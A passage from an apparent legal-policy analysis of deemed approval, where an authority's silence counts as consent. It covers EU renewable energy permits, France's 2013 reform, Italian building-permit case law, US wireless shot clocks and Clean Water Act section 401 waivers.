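Treating silence as approval has different consequences at an intermediate step than at the final permit. Suppose a company applies to build a wind farm, and the permit authority asks an aviation body whether the turbines would interfere with flights. If the aviation body does not reply in time and its silence counts as approval, the permit authority can move on to the next step, but it still has to decide whether the company may build. Construction has not started, and the authority can still refuse because of noise or ask the aviation body again if the height of the turbines looks worrying. If silence counted as the final permit, the company could start building even though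 no authority had decided that it should.

HuffPost Greece's *ΕΕ*, a news report on the agreement, also explains that approval of a step does not automatically bring the final permit. In the June text, the article on renewable energy projects mentions only intermediate steps, but the recital that explains it would also let states apply tacit approval to "the final decision". The article is the better guide, because recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot create a rule that its articles do not contain.

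The safeguard works only if the authority that takes the final decision looks at the substance. The permit authority may know nothing about aviation and so have little basis for questioning a step that the law treats as approved. It can also infer very little from the aviation body's silence if that body is short of staff, and the Council of the EU lists inadequate staffing among the causes of slow permits. If several expert bodies miss their deadlines, an official could sign a permit that hardly anyone has examined.

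The recital also lists organising a consultation as an intermediate step. It is fairly clear what it means to approve a project by not commenting on it, but much less clear what it would mean to approve a consultation that nobody held. If the procedure continued without one, the people living near the wind farm would lose their chance to comment because an office had missed a deadline.

EU law allows silence to grant a final energy permit only for solar installations below 100 kilowatts. In its June position, the Council proposed to abolish permits for small solar installations, except for grid connection, because such installations are unlikely to significantly affect the environment or the grid. States could still require owners to notify the authorities. The change would replace deemed approval with a standing authorisation, so owners would not have to wait for a deadline to pass.

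De Graaf and Hoogstra had suggested a similar solution in 2013. They concluded that deemed approval is useful only for simple procedures that involve no third parties and pose little or no risk to the public interest. But they asked whether the state can still justify requiring a licence in such cases. General rules that every business has to follow might work better.

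## France and Italy make silence mean acceptance

France and Italy made deemed approval the general rule for requests to public authorities. The rule extends well beyond the services that Article 13(4) covers, but both countries excluded a great many requests from it. Italian courts have also spent years deciding whether silence can approve a project that the law forbids.

### France reverses a rule from 1864

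Until 2013, silence from a French authority generally meant refusal. A decree of 1864 introduced this rule for appeals to ministers, and a law of 1900 made it general. As Desprairies explained in *Le silence positif de l'administration en droit français* (2016), the rule protected citizens because an authority could otherwise have avoided every lawsuit by never taking a position. A person who received no answer could challenge the silence in court as a refusal.

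France's law of 12 November 2013 made two months' silence count as acceptance. The government introduced the change by an amendment during the parliamentary debate, which caused some surprise. The rule took effect for state authorities on 12 November 2014 and for local authorities and social security bodies a year later. Someone whose request goes unanswered can now often start the activity without going to court first.

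The rule applies only to a request for an individual decision under a procedure set by a law or regulation. If someone writes only to ask for information, the authority's silence cannot count as approval, because the writer hasn't requested a decision.

The request must also reach the right authority, as Portelli and Sueur (2015) point out in *Bilan d'application de la loi n° 2013-1005 du 12 novembre 2013*, the Senate's review of the reform. A request to approve a bar, for example, has to go to the prefect, the state's local representative. If it goes to the mayor instead, the period doesn't start until the prefect receives it. The mayor's office must forward the request but faces no penalty if it doesn't. Where silence means refusal, however, the period starts on receipt even if the request went to the wrong authority.

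Sueur suggested using this earlier starting point in both cases, but a colleague on the Senate committee predicted that this would cause havoc. The difference is justified because a deemed approval could bind a prefect who had never seen the request. A deemed refusal that comes too early does little harm, since it mainly lets the citizen go to court.

### More exceptions than cases under the rule

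In July 2015, Portelli and Sueur reported that the reform concerned 3,600 procedures before state authorities. Silence meant acceptance in a third of them (1,200), after two months in 730 and after a longer period in 470. In the other 2,400 it still meant refusal. Before the reform, silence had meant acceptance in 400 procedures, so the number had tripled (the review says it quadrupled). These figures count procedures, not requests, so they don't show what share of French applicants benefited.

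Requests such as complaints, civil servants' requests to their employer and most claims for money are automatically excluded from the principle. The government has to exclude others by decree. It excluded 1,800 procedures because deemed approval would conflict with France's international and European commitments, national security, civil liberties and constitutional principles, or public order. It excluded another 600 because of the object of the decision or for reasons of "good administration".

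In most of the first group, and in the money claims, a mistaken yes would harm people other than the applicant. If silence meant acceptance, the state could commit public funds, authorise someone to own a gun or grant refugee status because it lost a file, without anyone examining the claim. Some health insurance schemes are an exception to the exclusion of money claims. Under these schemes, silence commits the insurer to reimburse dental care or physiotherapy, where the sums are presumably modest and predictable.

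French rules for businesses that store or strip end-of-life vehicles treat silence differently for first applications and renewals. If an operator applies for approval for the first time, silence counts as refusal after 18 months. If an approved operator applies for renewal, silence counts as acceptance, though only after more than the ordinary two months. The authority has already approved an operator seeking renewal at least once, while accepting a first application by silence would let in an operator nobody had checked. Silence can also renew a medicine's marketing authorisation under French law.

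A common reason is harder to find for the 600 exclusions based on the object of the decision or on good administration, and Portelli called good administration a vague ground. These exclusions include requests to register a boat and to adapt a course for a disabled student. A deemed approval could hardly specify which adaptations the university had to make. But the student needs an answer, and a deemed refusal provides none of the help requested.

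The effect of the reform also varied between ministries. In March 2015, the reply to the deputy Tardy's *Question écrite n° 69487* listed 22 procedures in the Prime Minister's services, all handled by the general secretariat for defence and national security. Silence meant refusal in 21 of them. In the other, on transfers of encryption technology, silence had already meant acceptance before the reform. The economy ministry, replying to Tardy's *Question écrite n° 69498* in October 2015, reported 49 procedures in which silence meant acceptance, 30 of them new, and 44 in which it meant refusal.

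### Finding out which rule applies

Portelli and Sueur's main criticism was that citizens could not easily tell what silence meant. They gave the example of a parent dealing with the education authorities. Silence means yes after two months if the parent asks to move a child to another school partway through a stage of schooling, and after three months if the parent asks for a place at a school outside the family's catchment area. But silence means no after two months for admission to the classes that prepare students for France's selective colleges, and after eight months for a room in university housing.

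Each of these rules may be sensible. Silence can't create a free room, for instance. But the parent has to know all four. The government had published a list of procedures in which silence meant acceptance, but anyone looking for the exceptions had to search 42 decrees. The Conseil d'État, which advises the French government on legislation, had proposed applying the principle to whole areas of responsibility at a time, but the government did not do so. The senators asked for a single list of exceptions, a plain explanation with examples, and fewer exceptions.

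The deputy Morel-A-L'Huissier asked for the government's view in *Question écrite n° 88471*. In its December 2015 reply, the government conceded that its list suited experienced readers better than the general public. It had released the data for anyone to reuse and had invited technology companies and legal publishers to build simpler tools. In reply to his *Question écrite n° 88473*, it defended the exceptions as narrowly drawn but promised that working groups would review them and try to reduce their number.

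By mid-2016, with local authorities now included, Desprairies counted 59 decrees that set exceptions or different periods. The government had issued two of them that May, and in June it put a search tool online. Desprairies still thought it safest to check each request against the legal definition and the decrees. Some deputies had proposed a bill to abolish the exceptions left to the government's discretion and to cap the period at four months.

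This uncertainty weakens the rule even where silence does mean acceptance, because a cautious applicant will keep waiting after the two months have passed. A less cautious one may start without permission.

### Article 20 in Italy

Italy had adopted the principle earlier. Article 20 of Law 241/1990, the general law on administrative procedure, at first allowed deemed approval only in cases listed in a regulation. In 2005 the legislature made it the general rule for private applications, according to *Inerzia della pubblica amministrazione e permesso di costruire* (Casilli, 2026).

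Article 20 excludes whole fields:

- cultural heritage and landscape
- the environment and protection against hydrogeological risk, such as landslides
- national defence and public security
- immigration, asylum and citizenship
- health and public safety

It also excludes cases in which EU law requires a formal decision or another law treats silence as refusal, and the Prime Minister can add exclusions by decree. This resembles the approach the Conseil d'État recommended in France. An Italian applicant can read the main exclusions in one place, but it may still be unclear whether a particular project concerns the environment, for example.

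Italy's building code has its own version of the rule for building permits. An earlier version of the code treated silence as refusal, but silence now grants the permit unless the responsible official issues a reasoned refusal in time. The rule does not apply to land with environmental, landscape, cultural or hydrogeological restrictions.

Since 2020, a refusal issued after the deadline has had no effect in Italy. *Nodi irrisolti nel dialogo tra strumenti di semplificazione e istituti di partecipazione* (Tuccillo, 2026) describes a case in which a company applied for a building permit and the municipality found problems with the project. As Italian law requires, the municipality notified the company that it intended to refuse, and the company replied. The municipality then issued its refusal long after the deadline. In September 2025 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court,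 held that the company already had its permit.

The municipality argued that its notice had prevented a deemed approval, but the court held that the notice had only suspended the period. Before 2020, such a notice restarted the period from the beginning.

The municipality had written that it did not agree, so its silence granted the permit only because the law gave it that effect. This is consistent with the prevailing view among Italian lawyers, as Casilli reports it, that the silence is a fact with the same legal effects as an approval rather than a tacit decision. The Council of State has called deemed approval both the most effective remedy and the gravest sanction, because the authority loses its power to refuse.

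Tuccillo finds the result hard to defend. The only reasoning on file is the municipality's case against the project, and nothing explains why the project went ahead anyway. The same section of the court had ruled the other way in 2024, but it later distinguished that case because the parties' dealings had been long and complicated and the applicant had acted in bad faith. Tuccillo wants the legislature to settle the matter and suggests that silence after such a notice could count as a refusal, since the applicant would already know the reasons.

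Italian applicants also need a way to prove that they have an approval. Since 2021 they have been able to demand a certificate that the period has ended. A government decree of 19 February 2026 required authorities to issue the certificate electronically and automatically. If a procedure isn't online yet, the authority has ten days to email the certificate. If it misses that deadline, the applicant or the project's designer can replace the certificate with a formal declaration.

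### Whether silence can approve an unlawful project

Suppose a local plan allows two storeys, an owner applies to build three, and the municipality does not answer in time. The municipality should have refused, but Italian courts have disagreed about whether its silence gives the owner a permit.

On the older and stricter view, the owner has no permit, because one arises only if the deadline passes and the project meets every condition the law sets. The courts that took this view distinguished simplification from liberalisation. They reasoned that deemed approval spares the owner the wait for a decision but does not abolish the planning rules, so the owner cannot gain through silence a permit that the municipality could not lawfully have granted.

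In July 2022 the sixth section of the Council of State rejected this view and held that silence can count as approval even when an application does not comply with the law. Persico (2022) discusses the ruling in *Silenzio-assenso e tutela del legittimo affidamento*. Two months later the fourth section still required compliance with the planning rules. In *Il silenzio-assenso sulla domanda di permesso di costruire*, Monzani (2023) considered that stricter than the legislation appeared to be.

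The fourth section has since changed its position. In ruling 1878/2026 of 9 March 2026, it gave its reasons for adopting the more recent view. Article 20 sets no conditions for approval by silence beyond those for submitting an application, and courts should not invent any. If approval depended on full compliance, it would be very hard to tell whether a permit existed, and owners would lose the certainty the rule should give them. The legislation also expressly lets an authority annul an unlawful approval that arose by silence, a power that would have no purpose if silence could never produce one. Finally, the rule that late refusals have no effect implies that the approval arises when the period ends.

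This interpretation of the legislation is persuasive, especially the argument from the power to annul. The argument from certainty is weaker than it looks, because the municipality can still take away the permit for the three-storey house, normally within six months under Parlamento italiano's *Legge 2 dicembre 2025, n. 182* (2025). The stricter view has a point about who should bear the risk, because the owner chose to apply for a third storey and the neighbours had no part in the application or the missed deadline.

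The owner in the March 2026 case nevertheless lost. The owner had applied to convert an attic into living space, heard nothing and asked for a certificate of deemed approval. The municipality refused because documents on energy efficiency were missing. The Council of State agreed that no approval had arisen, because the building code requires the designer to declare that the project complies with energy efficiency rules. Without this declaration the application was not valid, so silence could not count as approval, even though the municipality had not asked for the document in time.

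The court's position, as Casilli sets it out, makes the result depend on the kind of defect.

| Defect in the application | Does silence approve it? |
|---|---|
| An element that the building code itself requires is missing, such as the designer's declaration | No |
| The law excludes deemed approval for this type of case | No |
| The applicant made false declarations | No |
| A document that only regional or local rules require is missing | Yes |
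| The project breaks planning rules | Yes |

If silence approves a defective application, the authority can still annul the approval, according to *Permesso di costruire* (2026), a summary by ANCE, the Italian builders' association. Before the deadline, the authority can also ask for missing documents and reject the application if they don't arrive.

The legislature had meanwhile sided with the more recent view. According to ANCE's *Dl Pnrr* (2026), the February decree aimed to give businesses and professionals more certainty. The decree added a sentence to Article 20 under which silence approves an application unless the responsible authority did not receive it or it lacks what is needed to identify what the applicant wants and why. Parliament converted the decree into permanent law on 20 April 2026, and Gazzetta Ufficiale (2026) published the combined text.

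In 2026 an Italian owner can generally obtain a permit by silence for a project that breaks planning rules. But the new sentence may not end the litigation. Latour (2026), in the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, describes the limit as applying to applications that would otherwise be practically empty. The attic application was not empty, and its owner argued that it identified the building work precisely. Casilli sees the ruling as fully in line with the decree, because the law for each sector determines which elements are essential. An owner could answer that an attic conversion can be identified without an energy declaration. Future disputes are therefore likely to be more about which documents are essential than about whether the project was lawful.

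### No evidence of faster decisions

Deemed approval should give authorities a reason to answer sooner, since they otherwise lose the chance to refuse. None of the sources cited here shows that the French or the Italian rule shortened decisions. Portelli and Sueur write that the French reform led to faster replies but give no figures. The government's replies to deputies give the number of procedures but not how long decisions took. Casilli and Tuccillo analyse Italian court rulings and report no decision times either.

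The rule does limit how long some applicants wait, provided they can tell that silence has approved their request, but it may not make the authority examine requests any faster. In the two Italian cases, municipalities missed their deadlines even though silence could grant the permit, and one had already written down its objections. Such cases cannot show how often authorities miss these deadlines, because nobody has a reason to sue over silence when an authority answers on time.

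The French timetable would allow a better test. Researchers could compare decision times in state procedures that switched to deemed approval in November 2014 with those in local procedures that switched a year later. They would also have to compare the decisions themselves, because an official short of time can meet a deadline by refusing.

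## Deadlines for US wireless sites and building permits

A company that wants to put up or alter a wireless antenna in the US usually needs permission from a city or county. Federal law limits how long the local authority may take to decide, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has turned those limits into fixed periods called shot clocks. If the authority misses the deadline on an application for certain changes to an existing site, the company receives a deemed approval, which American lawyers call a deemed grant. For most other sites, the company instead has grounds to sue.

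### Changes that the authority has to approve

Under section 6409(a) of the Spectrum Act of 2012, a local government "may not deny, and shall approve" a request to add, remove or replace transmission equipment on an existing tower or base station, as long as the work does not substantially change the structure's physical dimensions. According to the FCC's *Build America* (2025), a notice proposing new rules for wireless sites, a change is substantial if it exceeds set limits on height, width or the number of equipment cabinets, or involves digging outside the current site. It is also substantial if it defeats the structure's disguise or breaks certain conditions of an earlier approval.

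The FCC's 2014 rules gave authorities 60 days to approve these requests. Suppose a phone company asks a county on 1 March for permission to replace the antennas on a tower with slightly larger ones. The county has until 30 April to decide. If it does not, the request is deemed granted. The grant takes effect only when the county receives written notice from the company that the period has ended and the request is deemed granted. If the notice arrives on 4 May, the company may start work that day.

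The letter sets the date from which the company may build. A county that has lost track of the application also learns from the letter that work is about to start. American applicants write this proof themselves, while Dutch and German applicants must get theirs from the authority that missed the deadline.

A deemed grant is easy to justify here because the county has little discretion. If the request meets the conditions of section 6409(a), the county must approve it, so the deemed grant gives the company what it was already entitled to. An English council that misses its 42-day deadline, by contrast, might have had good reasons to refuse the extension.

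The deemed grant also made the FCC's 2014 order easier to defend in court than a requirement that officials sign permits would have been. Under the Constitution, the federal government may not force state and local officials to carry out a federal programme, and local governments argued that the order did this. In *Montgomery County v. FCC* (2015), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit disagreed, because local officials did not have to do anything. If they failed to act, the request would be granted by default.

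The rule works less well when the parties disagree about whether a request qualifies. Suppose the tower is disguised as a pine tree and the new antennas would stick out of the branches. In 2020 the FCC said a change defeats a disguise if a reasonable person would no longer find the disguise effective. A company and a county could easily apply this test to the same tree and reach different answers. Another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held in 2024 that the FCC should have invited public comment before adopting the test, and the FCC proposed it again in its 2025 notice.

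If the county misses the deadline, the company can claim a deemed grant for antennas that the county may have been entitled to refuse. The 2014 order lets the county challenge the grant by arguing that the request never qualified, but the county has to take the case to court, possibly after work has started.

### Other sites, where the applicant has to sue

Section 332(c)(7) of the Communications Act covers wireless sites more generally, including new towers. It lets the local authority approve or refuse an application. The authority may not unreasonably favour one provider over another or effectively prohibit wireless service, and it must act "within a reasonable period of time". If it does not, anyone harmed by the delay has 30 days to sue, and the court must decide the case quickly.

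The FCC first defined a reasonable period in 2009. In its 2018 Small Cell Order, it added shorter periods for small wireless facilities, such as compact antennas on street lights. The table shows the periods as the FCC summarised them in 2025.

| Application | Period | If the authority misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying change under section 6409(a) | 60 days | Deemed grant, effective when the applicant gives notice |
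| Small facility on an existing structure | 60 days | The applicant can sue |
| Small facility on a new structure | 90 days | The applicant can sue |
| Other facility on an existing structure | 90 days | The applicant can sue |
| Other facility on a new structure | 150 days | The applicant can sue |

Under section 332(c)(7), the period starts when the applicant submits an application, even an incomplete one. The authority can pause the period by giving timely notice of what is missing.

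If the phone company applies on 1 March to build a new tower in a field, the county has 150 days, until 29 July, to decide. If the county has not decided by then, the company is still not allowed to build, but it can sue until 28 August. The county can still argue that this application needed more time, because the 150 days are only presumed to be reasonable.

In 2018 the FCC considered a deemed grant for these sites too. It wrote that "there may be merit" to the idea but decided that its new framework should be enough. Under that framework, a missed deadline for a small facility counts as both a failure to act and a presumed prohibition of service. The FCC therefore expected applicants to have a straightforward case, and expected courts to order the authority to issue the permit except in extraordinary circumstances. It said it might reconsider if this approach proved insufficient.

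In *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit upheld the FCC's shot clocks and its decision not to adopt a deemed grant. The court found that the FCC had reasonably explained why the new framework would reduce delays. The ruling does not settle whether the FCC could adopt a deemed grant later, on different evidence.

Courts have not always given applicants the quick remedy that the FCC expected. In 2022 a federal court ordered the town of Colonie, New York, to approve AT&T's small facility immediately and issue all the permits. In 2023 another federal court found that the city of Berkeley, California, had missed its deadline without sufficient justification. But it declined to order the city to issue Verizon's permit and postponed deciding on a remedy until it had ruled on another of the company's claims.

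An applicant can therefore pay for a lawsuit, prove that the authority is late, and still have to wait. The advantage is that a judge can consider the circumstances before anyone builds. This matters more for a new tower than for replacement antennas, since the authority might lawfully have refused the tower and the neighbours would have to live with it. Accordingly, the county has to sue to stop a deemed grant under section 6409(a), while the company has to sue to overcome the county's silence under section 332(c)(7).

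### The FCC reconsiders deemed grants

In September 2025, the FCC asked whether its shot clocks were preventing unreasonable delay or whether it should reconsider its 2018 decision. It also asked what legal basis it would have for a deemed grant, and suggested that unreasonable delay might itself be an unlawful prohibition of service. Section 332(c)(7) already allows an applicant to sue when an authority fails to act, so local governments can argue that Congress chose that remedy and that the FCC may not replace it with a deemed grant.

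The FCC also cited *Tillman Infrastructure v. Culpeper County* (2025), in which the Fourth Circuit held that under a Virginia statute, a locality that misses the deadline for deciding an application loses its power to act on it. This resembles the Italian rule that a late refusal has no effect. But the ruling is weak support for a federal deemed grant, because the Virginia legislature had written the consequence into the statute.

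Companies argue that they need firm deadlines to plan construction. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, told the FCC that providers still had trouble getting all the permits they needed within the shot clocks. *ISPs, Cities Still Miles Apart on Permitting* (Neenan, 2026) reports that in a parallel debate about cables, a trade group argued that 30 more days can make a company miss a construction season and send its crews elsewhere.

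Local governments reply that they need to review projects for safety. Lawyers for a group of 21 cities and counties also argued that the industry had collected few complaints compared with the number of local governments in the country. Neither side's evidence shows how common delay is. To measure this, the FCC would need to know how many applications authorities received and how many they decided late.

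Opponents of deadlines also say that some reviews are slow because authorities lack the resources to process lengthy applications, as Broadband Breakfast's *Local Governments Push Back on House Broadband Permitting Bill* (2026) reports. If they are right, a deemed grant would not speed up reviews much, since it does not pay for more staff. It would mainly let companies build more sites before anyone has finished checking them. A deemed grant is more likely to help where an authority has the staff but gives these applications low priority.

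The FCC has so far proposed a milder rule for cables. Its *Build America* (2026), issued in June, would give state and local governments 120 days to process every authorisation a company needs to use public land along roads. If a government missed that deadline, the FCC would presume that it had unlawfully prohibited the service, but the government could rebut the presumption. Several companies and trade groups asked for 60 days for ordinary projects and 90 for complex ones, and the cities opposed any federal deadline.

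The FCC has apparently not yet decided whether to adopt a deemed grant for wireless sites. Its regulatory agenda projected that final wireless rules would take effect on 2 November 2026, though its dates were subject to revision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Agenda Targets November to Finalize Wireless Siting Rules* (2026). National Law Review's *FCC Download* (2026) lists no wireless siting order among the decisions from the FCC's 29 October meeting, and there was no sign of one by early December.

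### A bill that would have extended deemed grants

Congress could avoid the question of the FCC's powers by changing the statute. Representative Buddy Carter of Georgia introduced H.R. 2289 to do this in March 2025. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *American Broadband Deployment Act of 2025* (2026) gives the bill's text and the committee's reasons for supporting it.

The bill would keep periods of 60 to 150 days for wireless sites, but a request would be deemed granted if the authority missed the deadline. As under section 6409(a), the company would first have to notify the authority in writing that the deadline had passed. The grant would take effect on the day the authority received the notice, and the company could then build without further action by the authority. A single period would cover all the state and local permits the project needed. The company and the authority could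 agree to pause it only once, for up to 30 days.

The bill would therefore apply the remedy from section 6409(a) to projects that an authority may lawfully refuse. The authority would learn from the notice that it had missed the deadline, but by then it could no longer examine the project. The League of Minnesota Cities objected to letting construction start after a missed deadline, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Buddy Carter Brings Stalled Shot Clock Bill* (2026).

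The bill would not require any notice for federal land. Federal agencies already have 270 days to decide an application to install communications equipment on their property, and the bill would deem an undecided application granted the day after that deadline. An agency that had lost an application for a cable could therefore approve it without knowing until installation began.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee supports this part of the bill with a figure from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Since the 270-day deadline took effect, 36 per cent of permit reviews at the Bureau of Land Management and the Forest Service have taken longer than that. This is good evidence that a deadline without a consequence does not ensure a timely decision, but not that a deemed grant would ensure one. If the agencies carried on as before, the bill would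 approve roughly a third of the applications before the agencies had finished reviewing them.

Local governments that opposed the bill had told House leaders that the real delays were on federal land, and the figure also gives some support to that claim. But without a comparable figure for local permits, it can't show that federal agencies are slower than cities and counties.

The bill would also put into law an existing procedure for consulting Native American tribes about new wireless sites. The company sends the tribe a form describing the project, and the tribe can say whether the project might affect places of religious and cultural significance. If the tribe has not replied within 30 days of when it received the form, or can reasonably be expected to have received it, the company can refer the matter to the FCC. The FCC then tells the tribe that it has another 15 days to reply. If the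 tribe still does not reply, the company can go ahead.

This is closer to a no-objection procedure than to a deemed grant. The company's form can go astray, so a second notice from the FCC makes the tribe's silence better evidence that it has no objection. But a small tribal office that receives more forms than it can read may still stay silent about a site that matters to it.

H.R. 2289 has stalled. The committee approved it in December 2025 by 26 votes to 24, with Republicans in favour and Democrats against. In April 2026 the House Rules Committee postponed considering the bill after local governments lobbied against it, so the House did not vote (Broadband Breakfast, *Local Orgs Happy to See Broadband Permitting Bill Stalled*, 2026). On 1 December, Carter acknowledged that the bill would not pass in the current Congress (Neenan, *Carter Continues to Back His Permitting Bill*, 2026). A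 supporter would have to reintroduce it after the new Congress meets in January, when Democrats take control and Carter will no longer be a member.

The House did pass a different permitting package on the same day and sent it to the president (Neenan, 2026, *House Passes Permitting Package*). That package would exempt some federally funded broadband cable projects from environmental review. The summaries Broadband Breakfast consulted mention no deadlines for local authorities.

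### California requires notice to the public

States also use deemed approval for permits unrelated to antennas. Pennsylvania's Act 45 of 2025 applies it to certain air permits, and California has long applied it to development projects such as housing. Under California's Permit Streamlining Act, an agency's silence counts as approval only if the public has had the notice the law requires, a condition the federal antenna rules lack.

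Suppose a builder applies to put up a small block of flats, and on 1 March the city determines that the project is exempt from environmental review. The city then has 60 days, until 30 April, to approve or reject it. If the city misses that deadline, the builder has a deemed approval, but only if the city has notified the neighbours as the law requires.

On its own, this condition would let a city miss the deadline and still keep control of the project, as long as it never sent the public notice. The Act therefore lets the builder give the notice instead, after warning the city seven days in advance. The builder's notice must describe the project and state that it will be deemed approved if the city does not act within 60 days, which run from the date of the notice.

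In the antenna cases, the company writes only to the authority, after the deadline for a decision has passed. The Californian builder also notifies the neighbours, while the city can still refuse. Neighbours can object and press the city to decide, but an objection does not extend the deadline. If the city still does nothing, the builder gets the approval.

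## How authorities respond to deemed-approval deadlines

An authority about to miss a deadline can decide at once or let silence take effect, but it can also try to move the deadline, or refuse the request so as to keep control of it. American states have done both of the latter under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution, and court records show how in detail.

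### A veto that lapses after a year

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Water Act Section 401* (2025), anyone who needs a federal licence for an activity that may discharge into protected waters must give the federal agency a certification that the project meets water quality requirements. The state where the discharge would begin usually issues the certification. If the state refuses, the agency may not issue the licence. The state can also attach conditions, which become part of the licence.

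The state has to act on a certification request within a reasonable period, at most one year after receiving it, or it waives the certification. For example, if a company wants a new licence for a hydroelectric dam, the state decides only on the certification. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses dams and interstate gas pipelines, decides on the licence. If the state misses the deadline, it loses its veto, but the company still needs FERC's approval, which FERC can refuse for other reasons.

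Losing the veto still affects a state for decades. Dam licences run for 30 to 50 years, according to *The Unmistakable Need for BAAJA's Clean Water Act 401 Reform*, a Breakthrough Journal article that argues for limiting the states' powers. A state that misses the deadline loses its chance to require, for example, a minimum flow of water below the dam during that time.

### Withdrawing and resubmitting the same request

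Suppose the state receives the company's request on 1 March, and by the following February its staff have not finished studying the effect on fish. They tell the company that without more time they will have to refuse. On 20 February the company withdraws its request and immediately resubmits it. The state treats this as a new request, so it has until 20 February of the next year to act. The company and the state can repeat this every year, and FERC can't issue the licence in the meantime because the state has neither certified the project nor waived certification.

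The company avoids a refusal, and if the dam already exists, it can usually keep operating under the old licence. But the delay postpones the environmental protections that a new licence would bring, as Breakthrough Journal points out. A company that wants to build a new pipeline earns nothing from it while waiting, so it has much less reason to agree freely to a delay.

In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019), a third party brought the challenge. PacifiCorp's licence for its dams on the Klamath River had expired in 2006. In a 2010 settlement, the company, California and Oregon agreed that PacifiCorp would withdraw and resubmit its certification requests every year while the parties prepared to remove several of the dams. The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, had not joined the settlement.

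The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that both states had waived certification because a state and an applicant could not get around the one-year limit by agreeing to keep withdrawing and resubmitting the same request. A deadline does little for third parties if the requester and the decider can extend it by agreement.

The court also noted that 27 of the 43 licence applications then before FERC were waiting for a state's certification, four of them for more than a decade. These figures don't show who caused the delays. *EPA proposes overhaul of water permit sign-off rules*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, claims that states have long used delays and refusals to stop projects they oppose. But some applicants had not supplied the studies the states needed.

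### Later decisions limit the ruling

Appeals courts have since distinguished between a state that arranges for an applicant to withdraw and a state that merely accepts the withdrawal.

In 2021 the Fourth Circuit set aside FERC's finding that North Carolina had waived certification of a small hydroelectric project when the owner withdrew and resubmitted its request. The court held that the evidence did not show that the state had coordinated with the owner to gain time. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in 2022 for three projects in California. The applicants were public bodies that had not completed the environmental reviews required by state law, and they withdrew their requests to avoid a refusal. In *Village of Morrisville v. FERC* (2025), the D.C. Circuit also found no waiver where a Vermont utility had withdrawn its requests on its own initiative and for its own benefit.

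This makes sense when the applicant is responsible for the delay, since it could otherwise withdraw its request and then claim that the state had lost its veto. But the distinction is hard to apply. If an official mentions that a refusal is likely and the applicant withdraws the next morning, the applicant chose to withdraw, but the official may have known that it would.

### The federal rule in 2026

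The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which writes the regulations under section 401, has changed its position twice since *Hoopa Valley*. Its 2020 rule barred states from asking applicants to withdraw and resubmit. The 2023 rule, which EPA's *CWA Section 401 Regulatory Requirements* dates to 27 November, dropped the ban. On 2 December 2026, EPA (2026) announced a final rule that restores the ban.

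The new rule keeps the one-year limit and sets a single list of the information a request must contain. It takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews* (2026). The 2023 rule therefore remained in force in December.

EPA describes the ban as covering requests by states. An applicant that expects a refusal could presumably still withdraw on its own initiative, as the applicants did in the cases that limited *Hoopa Valley*.

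The day after EPA's announcement, the president signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), according to The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The Act changes section 401 itself. Before it passed, Breakthrough Journal reported that the bill would limit certification to specified water quality requirements and make refusals harder to justify. Under the bill, opponents could still challenge a state's certification decision in court, but not a waiver. If the enacted text keeps that difference, people downstream will have less protection when a state fails to review a project than when it makes a mistake in its review.

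EPA proposed its rule in January, months before senators introduced the bill. The Act prevails where the two conflict, so EPA may soon have to revise the rule it has just finished.

### Incomplete applications and late questions

Authorities can also gain time by saying that the period has not started. Article 13 of the Services Directive allows for this, because the period runs only from a complete application. Section 401 refers to receipt of the request, but New York still tried to count from a complete application.

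The state's environmental department received a certification request from the Millennium Pipeline Company in November 2015. It soon declared the application incomplete because FERC had not finished its environmental review of the pipeline. FERC published that review in May 2016, and in June the department asked the company for more information, which the company provided by the end of August. The department then claimed it had a year from that point, and refused certification on 30 August 2017, 21 months after receiving the request.

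In *New York State Department of Environmental Conservation v. FERC* (2018), the Second Circuit held that the one-year review period had started in November 2015, so the state had waived certification. The court reasoned that if the period started only once the application was complete, a state could keep asking for more information and never have to decide.

The department may well have needed the information, since a pipeline's effect on a stream is hard to judge before the environmental review is available. A request for a study that is really needed can look the same as one meant to delay the deadline. Starting the period when the state receives the application prevents that kind of delay, but it makes the state decide without the study if it arrives late.

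A deadline for asking questions is a more precise solution. A bill the House of Representatives passed would have required states to identify in writing, within 90 days, all the materials they needed, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *House Approves Sweeping Clean Water Act Reforms*. The FCC's shot clocks for wireless sites limit pauses in a similar way. But this kind of deadline depends on someone reading the file early. An office with a backlog may protect itself by sending every applicant a long standard list in the first weeks, and only later find out what it should have asked.

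The version of BAAJA the Senate passed would also give federal agencies 30 days to determine whether certain applications for renewable energy projects on federal land were complete, and another 30 days to decide them or defer them with a written list of next steps. The law firm Cox, Castle & Nicholson warns in *Federal Reform Bill Promises Faster Permitting For Renewable Energy Projects* (2026) that local staff could still stall a project by deferring the decision. The firm made this prediction before the deadlines had applied to anyone, but New York's conduct makes it plausible.

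### Extensions and protective denials

An authority can also ask the applicant for more time. When it has the power to refuse, the applicant's agreement may not mean much.

In April 2015, the company behind the Constitution Pipeline, a planned gas pipeline from Pennsylvania into New York, withdrew and resubmitted its certification request because New York's environmental department had asked it to. This gave the department another year, and it used almost all of it before refusing. After *Hoopa Valley*, FERC decided that New York had waived certification, and it affirmed this in December 2019, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. By resubmitting, the company had given up its best argument, that the year was over, and it got that argument back only through litigation, more than three years after the refusal.

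California has tried to limit this kind of pressure in its Permit Streamlining Act, the law under which a block of flats can be approved because a city did not decide in time. An agency may not require an applicant to waive the deadlines as a condition of accepting or processing an application. This stops an agency from putting a waiver on its standard form, but it does little for a builder who is told at a public meeting to accept a postponement or be refused that evening.

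If the applicant won't agree to an extension, the authority can issue a protective denial. In the Millennium case, the Second Circuit noted that a state that considered a request incomplete could refuse it "without prejudice", leaving the applicant free to apply again.

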